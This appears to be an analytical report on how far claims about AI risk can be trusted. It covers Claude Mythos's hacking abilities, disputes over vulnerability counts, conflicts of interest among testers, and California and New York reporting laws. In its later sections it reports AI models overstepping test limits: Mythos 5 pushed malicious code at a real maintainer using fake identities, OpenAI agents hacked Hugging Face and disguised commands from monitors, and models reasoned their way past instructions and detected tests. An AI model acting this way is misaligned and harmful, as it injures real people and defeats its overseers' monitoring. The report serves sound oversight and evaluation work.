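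A month later the institute tested a newer version, which took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. However, Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one Glasswing partners had been using since 7 April. If so, the partners' model had not improved between the two tests, and the institute's first test had understated what that model could do.

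The two versions also explain part of the public disagreement. Some sceptics said Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, that was roughly true of the early version, but not of the version Anthropic gave its partners.

Anthropic's claim about exploitation has held up well. Its critics had their best arguments on other points.

### Finding flaws

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). After testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Outsiders could not check most of the partners' findings because the partners were still fixing the flaws.

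Epoch AI therefore looked at public records from 21 notable organisations. They recorded 142% more high and critical flaws than the 2025 baseline in April, and 262% more in May.

The organisations were also searching much harder. Suppose a company used to spend $10,000 a month looking for flaws and found 10. It then receives $100,000 in credits and finds 36. The count is up 260%, but the cost per flaw has risen from $1,000 to about $2,800. The new model might still be better, since the easiest flaws are usually found first. But the count alone isn't enough to tell whether the increase came from the model or the extra spending.

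Anthropic's own costs show that the amount of searching can matter. The company ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for just under $20,000 in total. One run, which cost less than $50, found a 27-year-old flaw, and the others produced several dozen more findings. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

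The best-known test of Mythos on a single program had a much less impressive result. The program was curl, a free tool for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that it runs on perhaps thirty billion devices. In May someone with access to Mythos used it to scan curl's code for him, and the model reported five "confirmed" security flaws. Curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. It judged three to be false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last to be an ordinary bug.

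Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he saw no evidence that Mythos was more advanced. He also said that curl was only one program and that Mythos might do much better on others.

Epoch AI suggested that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos could have found. That may be true, but many flaws remained. In June, SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reported that curl's next release fixed 18 security flaws, all of low or medium severity. AISLE, a start-up that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, had found six of them. By November, the maintainers had confirmed 81 flaws in curl that year. Mythos's scan had therefore missed many real flaws, though a single scan is hardly comparable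 with months of work by many researchers.

Stenberg had no competing product to sell, but he has worked on curl for almost thirty years and says he takes criticism of it personally. A short list of flaws reflects well on his work. His figures are still good evidence, because he explained how his team classified each finding and because he had thanked the other AI tools for finding far more flaws.

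In November Anthropic's free OSS Scanner service sent curl another 45 reports. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as low-severity security flaws and found that 36 others were ordinary bugs. He praised the quality of the reports but thought they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so it had not presented them as catastrophic. Stenberg did not know which model the service used, so the result is weak evidence about Mythos in particular.

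Mythos is clearly good at finding flaws, but nobody has shown that it finds many more than earlier models for the same money. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. This would still be useful, because people have to check what the model reports.

### The dispute over Anthropic's count

The security company VulnCheck has tracked the results since April. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had 37,966 findings by November but had marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all entries published that year. It knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

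These numbers don't all measure the same thing, so it may be wrong to conclude from them that almost nothing came of the project. Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard (2026) shows how many findings had reached each stage by 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from all Claude models, before any checking | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
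| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The 37,966 candidates include every distinct crash or suspected flaw that any Claude model had flagged, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. Nobody had yet checked most of them, and maintainers could not fix flaws they had not heard about. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The share was about 6% in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) drew attention to the new dashboard.

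VulnCheck took its figure of 217 from Anthropic's ledger, a more detailed list that accompanies the dashboard. Anthropic has not explained why the dashboard shows 629. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed a similar gap in September, when the figures were 202 and 421, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger carefully. Repairs may also appear later in the ledger than on the dashboard. Even by the lower count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them, not 0.6%.

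VulnCheck also wrote that Anthropic had made 7,349 findings public. That is the number of entries in the ledger, but many contain little more than a hash, so the public can't yet read those findings.

Some of VulnCheck's criticisms are stronger. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real, but this figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. VulnCheck counted 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn and more than 1,600 that it had marked as duplicates. It could count these because Anthropic keeps the hashes of withdrawn findings in the ledger, which makes failures harder to hide.

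There is also good reason to doubt the severity ratings, which were central to the original warning.

| Date in 2026 | Findings | Agreement with the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| April | 198 reports that contractors had checked | Exactly the same rating in 89% |
| May | 1,752 findings the model rated high or critical | Reviewers confirmed 62% as high or critical |
| September | Findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |
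| November | 1,868 ledger entries that outside firms had reviewed | Exactly the same rating in 88% |

The April and November figures look much better than the others. The November figure covers only findings that had reached the ledger, so it probably leaves out many that reviewers had already rejected or downgraded. Maintainers may also rate flaws in their own software too leniently, though they usually know best how people use it. Anthropic's April estimate of how many severe flaws Mythos had found was probably too high, but not absurdly so. By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 flaws of high or critical severity in open-source software alone.

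Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which is weak evidence against the warning. Anthropic tells maintainers about a flaw before it tells the public, so one would expect few attacks if the flaws were harmless or if the early notice was working. The count also doesn't measure what attackers could have done if they had used Mythos.

VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so its service looks more valuable if most newly discovered flaws turn out not to matter. But it was right to demand evidence in April, when it could find only 40 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly credited to Glasswing. The security expert Schneier made a similar complaint in May in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Much more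 of the evidence is now public, though outsiders still can't examine most of the partners' findings.

### What other models could do

Within days of the announcement, AISLE's Stanislav Fort argued that far cheaper models could do much of the same work. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the relevant code and gave it to eight other models. All eight spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model worked it out completely.

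Critics objected that Fort had told the models where to look. One commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* said that finding a flaw in a million lines of code is very different from being handed three lines that contain one. A model that can recognise a flaw in a short extract may be useless for searching a whole program, especially if it also reports flaws where there are none.

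Fort's later results show how serious this problem is. He gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code, 10 of which contain a serious flaw. A model that flagged all 10 and also two-thirds of the sound pieces would raise 6,670 alarms, and only one in 667 would be right. Sound code that never contained a similar flaw might cause fewer false alarms, so this example may overstate the problem. One of the six models made no mistakes, but three trials are too few to rely on.

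Fort replied that a well-designed system around the model can choose which code to examine and filter out false alarms. Anthropic had used such a system too. Anthropic asked Claude to rank a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then assigned each copy of Mythos to a different file, so Mythos did not have to search an entire program at once either. But a file usually contains much more code than the extracts Fort supplied, and a Claude model had done the ranking.

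The argument that the surrounding system matters more than the model suits AISLE, because it sells the system and can use anyone's models. But Fort published his transcripts, including the embarrassing results from the repaired code, and said his tests did not show small models finding and exploiting a flaw on their own. None of the small models came up with the method Mythos had used to fit a large attack into a small space, although several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test. Fort thought this kind of inventiveness was what really set Mythos apart.

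Other evidence does not depend on AISLE. According to Aspen Digital, the security researcher Niels Provos replicated findings like those from Mythos using Claude models that anyone could buy, including Opus 4.6, and software to manage them. Replication is easier than discovery because the researcher already knows there is something to find. But Anthropic wrote in May that many publicly available models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

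The claim that only Mythos could find so many flaws was therefore wrong, and journalists and commentators made it more strongly than Anthropic did. Mythos did lead in exploiting flaws, but Anthropic never expected that lead to last long. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models at Mythos's level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

### How "found" became "broke into"

A much more alarming claim about Mythos became public in June, when Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), had told him about a test on American government systems. According to Warner, quoted in TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost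 All' US Classified Systems in Hours* changed "broke into" to "cracked" in its headline and "breached" in its first sentence, but noted that no government agency had confirmed the claim.

On 23 June an unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a milder account, which SecurityWeek carried in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

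If the official is right, somebody changed "found vulnerabilities in" to "broke into" before or while Warner spoke, but nobody has established whether it was Rudd or Warner. The public heard the stronger version first and the correction about twelve days later. The official also had a motive to deny the break-in, since the government would rather not admit that an AI model had broken into its secret systems.

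The second account made Mythos sound more powerful, without Anthropic having to say anything, because it was about exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Both accounts describe an exercise that the government had agreed to, so neither shows that an outsider with Mythos could have reached those systems.

### Whether releasing Mythos would have been dangerous

Anthropic's warning about releasing Mythos is the hardest of its claims to test, because the company did not release the model in April. The best argument for the warning is that Mythos could exploit flaws much faster than people could fix them. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and that his wife was now worried about his working hours. Most of those reports were unrelated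 to Glasswing, but they show how little spare capacity maintainers had.

Attackers with Mythos would have been searching the same code while those repairs were pending. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, but thought attackers might gain the advantage for a while. Epoch AI, which doubted some of Anthropic's other claims, also concluded that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

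Sceptics answered that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without causing a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most frightening predictions, but GPT-5.5 was worse at exploiting flaws than the version of Mythos that partners received. The AI Security Institute's tests also leave the danger uncertain, because they show what Mythos could do to a weakly defended network, not to a bank with a security team on duty.

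Despite the restrictions on access, unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor within two weeks of the announcement, according to an automatically generated summary in OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). The summary mentions fears of misuse but describes no attack. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it opened a later version, Mythos 5.1, to qualified security professionals. This gradual widening fits Anthropic's stated plan to give defenders a head start, but it would also suit a company that wanted to build demand.

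Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He runs its closest rival, OpenAI, which had a competing model, GPT-5.5, and its own security initiative, Daybreak. OpenAI had also faced much the same accusation over GPT-2. Altman's remark may fairly describe the effect, since Stenberg, who had much less to gain, also called the launch an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". On the day of the announcement, however, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary.

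The restriction is only moderate evidence that Anthropic believed its own warning. The company gave up sales to the public but gained publicity and a group of very large potential customers. It later told investors that a shortage of computing power was a risk to its business, and a company short of computing power loses less by limiting access.

The evidence supports the judgement that a general release in April without strong safeguards would have made attacks easier before maintainers were ready. Delaying for that reason was sensible, even though the delay was also good for Anthropic's business. Nobody has shown that a general release would have caused a disaster, and there isn't enough evidence to estimate how much damage it would have done.

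## Independent testers and their own conflicts of interest

Some of the best evidence about Mythos Preview came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no model to sell. An outside tester can run tests that a developer would rather avoid and publish results that the developer dislikes. Preparing for an outside review can also lead a developer to find problems it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into strangers' computer systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for a review by METR, it found a fourth incident, which the first search had missed because it left out a group of tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

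Outsiders also find weaknesses that developers have missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found "universal jailbreaks", which get a wide range of harmful requests past a filter, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters.

Independent testers depend on the cooperation of the developer, which chooses whom to let in, which version of the model to hand over and how long they may have it. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated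 and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI studying the behaviour of roughly 700 agents. A visit that short can uncover serious problems, but it is poor evidence that there are no others.

### Funding, access and the right to publish

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs the developers' money, but both have relied on voluntary agreements to test unreleased models. Most of the terms are not public.

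Governments also have interests in AI companies. Britain signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, partly in the hope of economic growth. When the Commerce Department relaunched CAISI that June, it told the centre to guard against foreign rules that would burden American technology. CAISI therefore has some reason to welcome evidence that Chinese models are behind. In a joint assessment in 2026, CAISI and AISI concluded that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind in its hacking abilities. AISI's involvement makes that conclusion more credible, because AISI has less reason to favour American companies.

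METR is a non-profit funded by donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it significant free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. That rule seems stricter than it once was. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an undated forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to such donations within limits, and listed them among its conflicting incentives.

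METR's access to unreleased models has improved. A post from about 2024, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, corrected a common belief that METR routinely received models before release. By 2026, METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before they came out, according to its *Updates*.

METR's right to publish varies from project to project. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report, but no company could veto METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For that study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' full written reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

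The companies still had much control. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could have left the study without the public hearing about it. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only when it thought the missing details mattered a lot to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

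The option to leave quietly is probably the most serious of these concessions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that staff use codenames for the developers whose unreleased models they test, and that only the researchers involved know which developer each codename refers to. There are good security reasons for this. But if a fifth company had joined the study and withdrawn after a bad result, readers would have seen nothing to make them suspect it.

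Other testers sell their services. According to Forkast, Irregular, a security company that works for several frontier developers, was the outside evaluator in the tests that led to the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. A commercial tester that embarrasses its customers may lose them, and a customer can usually stop a private test from becoming public.

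Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, began in 2023 with philanthropic grants. Many of its findings have reached the public through developers' system cards. This arrangement doesn't always favour the developer. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice in the system card for the version it released.

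### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence about auditors who depend on the firms they check comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They changed the rules for about half of the plants, chosen at random.

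At those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

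These figures show that a favourable audit was weak evidence that a plant was clean. If every clean plant passed, then out of 100 plants, 41 were clean and passed, and 52 of the 59 dirty ones passed too. A pass raised the chance that a plant was clean from 41% to only 44%. If the new rules cut false passes for particulates by the same 80%, about 10 dirty plants would pass, and a pass would raise the chance to about 80%.

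Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that did not pay them. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. But the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it can't show which of them caused most of the improvement.

The comparison with AI has limits. Experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous, whereas anyone with the right instrument can remeasure a chimney's emissions. There are also too few skilled AI testers for random assignment to work as it did in Gujarat. The repeat measurements would be easier to copy, because a second tester could rerun a random sample of the first tester's tests if the developer gave both access. Most of the best-known AI testers start from a better position than Gujarat's auditors,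 because the companies they test don't pay them. Their weakness is that they depend on developers for access, which a central pool of money would not provide.

### Rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, used to sell their ratings to investors. Around 1970 they began to charge the borrowers instead. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), so for a while borrowers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for ratings of the same corporate bonds.

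*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from Moody's and S&P. When only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The agencies were not randomly assigned to charge borrowers, but the timing is hard to explain unless charging them led to higher ratings.

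The better-known failure came with the financial crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US commission that investigated the crisis. That figure alone is weaker evidence that the ratings depended on who paid for them, because the agencies' models were also poor and few people expected house prices to fall across the whole country.

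Borrowers could also ask several agencies for an opinion and use the most favourable. AI developers can do something similar with test scores.

### Picking the best score

LMArena is a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. It ranks models by these votes, and developers often advertise their rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta could see all the results and decide which to make public.

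Chance alone can make the best score misleading. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two entries finished 17 points apart.

Meta also published the score of an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta had labelled the score as experimental, but many readers would have assumed it was for the downloadable version.

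Several of the paper's contributors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had models in the same ranking. LMArena replied that any developer could test privately, and that new votes after a model's release would remove most of the effect of luck. This is a good answer only if the developer releases the version it tested.

LMArena tightened its rules after the Maverick episode, but it now earns money from some of the companies it ranks. It began as a university project, raised $100 million from investors in May 2025, and started selling evaluations to AI companies later that year. Its rankings may still be accurate despite this conflict of interest.

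Epoch AI, which later estimated Mythos's lead over other models, had a conflict of interest of its own. OpenAI had paid for its mathematics test, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power and an earlier version of the model, so the gap does not prove cheating. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that supports a lot of AI safety work. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic.

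### What testers gain from alarm

Testers who depend on developers have a reason to be lenient, but donors and governments may give more when AI looks dangerous. METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Nobody can tell how much of that was due to alarming results and how much to donors sensibly judging that more capable models need more testing.

Like many employees of the AI companies, the testers tend to be people who were already worried about AI risk. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, is a former OpenAI researcher who fears that AI could kill everyone. Someone with that view may look harder for danger and accept evidence of it more readily.

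One way to check for this bias is to see whether a tester publishes dull or reassuring results, and both organisations do. METR's *Why donate?* bases its appeal for money partly on a trial with an unalarming result, in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. AISI reported that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but added that the models might have behaved well because they detected that they were being tested.

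Test results can also look worse than they should when a model recognises the test. In September 2026 AISI published the post "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it also wrote, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated. AISI disclosed both figures and pointed out that the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. A reader who saw only the first figure could easily overestimate how often the model would do this to real people.

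### Claude Mythos 5 and the July 2026 test

In July 2026 AISI set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated computer networks, and two of them took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, 43 of them with Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

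AISI and Anthropic each had a reason to blame the other's work, and there was evidence that both the test and the model were at fault. AISI admitted that mistakes in some prompts had made the exercise appear impossible to finish by permitted means. It had also not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system for monitoring the tests live. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

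Outsiders criticised the preparation too. An unnamed source told Axios that the parties had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* called AISI's disclosure "admirably thorough" but asked why, four days after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack, AISI was running such tests without better monitoring.

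On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations after sharing their findings with each other. Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer, a real person, and had often written that he was part of the exercise. The main question was whether it attacked him because it sincerely believed this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, added facts showing that he was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation.

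With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers separately asked it about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it reached whatever conclusion let it continue the task.

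Anthropic had come to a similar view of its own earlier incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement, against its own interest, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic also accepted AISI's finding that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise in nine runs and affected real people. Both admissions make it less plausible that AISI was merely excusing its own mistakes.

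AISI and Anthropic also built simulations to see how often other models would behave this way. Anthropic based its version on one of its own incidents.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |

The two columns count different acts in different scenarios, so they don't contradict each other. But someone who saw only AISI's figures would think the newer models had almost stopped misbehaving. In this case, the developer published the less flattering numbers about its own products.

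XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the investigators disagreed about why the newer models did better. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that newer models are better at recognising a test. Anthropic had found some evidence for the first in its study of the earlier incidents, where extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out the second, because Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The team added that it could not confidently explain the improvement without more information about the models' training, which only Anthropic has.

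Outsiders can't check much of the rest either. All of AISI's results depend on unredacted transcripts that only a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could study. Independent researchers would also struggle to repeat the experiments because, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. AISI itself depended on Anthropic for some of its tools. It ran its simulations with Petri, which Anthropic had developed, and used Opus 5 to run the large set of scenarios. Anthropic did release the full transcript of one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

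AISI agreed to share its transcripts with METR for an independent review. METR is better placed than either party to judge what happened, but it receives money from AISI and free use of models from Anthropic.

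## Laws and reporting rules that make misleading statements costly

Independent testers can examine only what developers agree to show them. A law can force developers to disclose more and punish them for misleading the public. The threat of punishment gives people more reason to believe what developers say.

The executive from an earlier example calls a technology safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous. Listeners who start with a 20% estimate of danger lower it only to about 17% when he reassures them. If a new penalty made him call a dangerous technology safe only 20% of the time, the same reassurance would lower their estimate to 5%, and his silence would raise it to 80%.

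A penalty deters lying only if it is large compared with what the company gains. If a false assurance lets a developer avoid a month's delay that would cost it $500 million, and officials have a one-in-five chance of proving the assurance false, the company still profits on average unless the penalty exceeds $2.5 billion.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

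The law forbids frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and control catastrophic risks. They may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

Under Public.Law's codified version of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the ban does not apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". This usually protects honest errors but may not protect sincere bias, because an executive who believes an assurance can still break the law if the evidence gave a reasonable person no grounds to believe it.

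The ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. Misleading statements about a chatbot's effect on teenagers would have to be addressed under other laws.

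Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $10 billion. The penalty also applies only to large developers, so a smaller company can break the ban without risking this fine.

A large developer can face the same penalty for breaking its own framework. This turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that pledges to test every model for a month takes a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A developer must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it can report that it used none.

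### What Californian developers and their staff can report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Most of the definitions require actual harm, such as a death after a loss of control, or a catastrophe of the size described above. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

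OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no reported injuries and no reported damage near $1 billion, so only the clause about deception might apply. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. But OpenAI said that no attempt it had seen affected the logs its monitors read. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the year's best-known AI security incident, which is a weakness in the reporting rule.

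The public will not see the reports, which are exempt from California's public-records law. The state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Readers may learn how many incidents happened without learning which companies had them, so the summary would help them judge the industry but not a particular developer's claims.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. A developer may not punish them for speaking up, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

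This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation, but many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. The new protection also applies only to reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It would not protect an employee who warned the public in a post, as Jacob Coxon did, or went to a newspaper.

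### New York, the European Union and federal law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the act closer to California's law.

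The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's ban on misleading statements, and the exception to that ban, almost word for word. Penalties can reach $3 million for violations after the first. The act has no whistleblower section.

New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they decide that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe so. This makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by never reaching a conclusion. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also add reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature, and large developers will fund its running costs.

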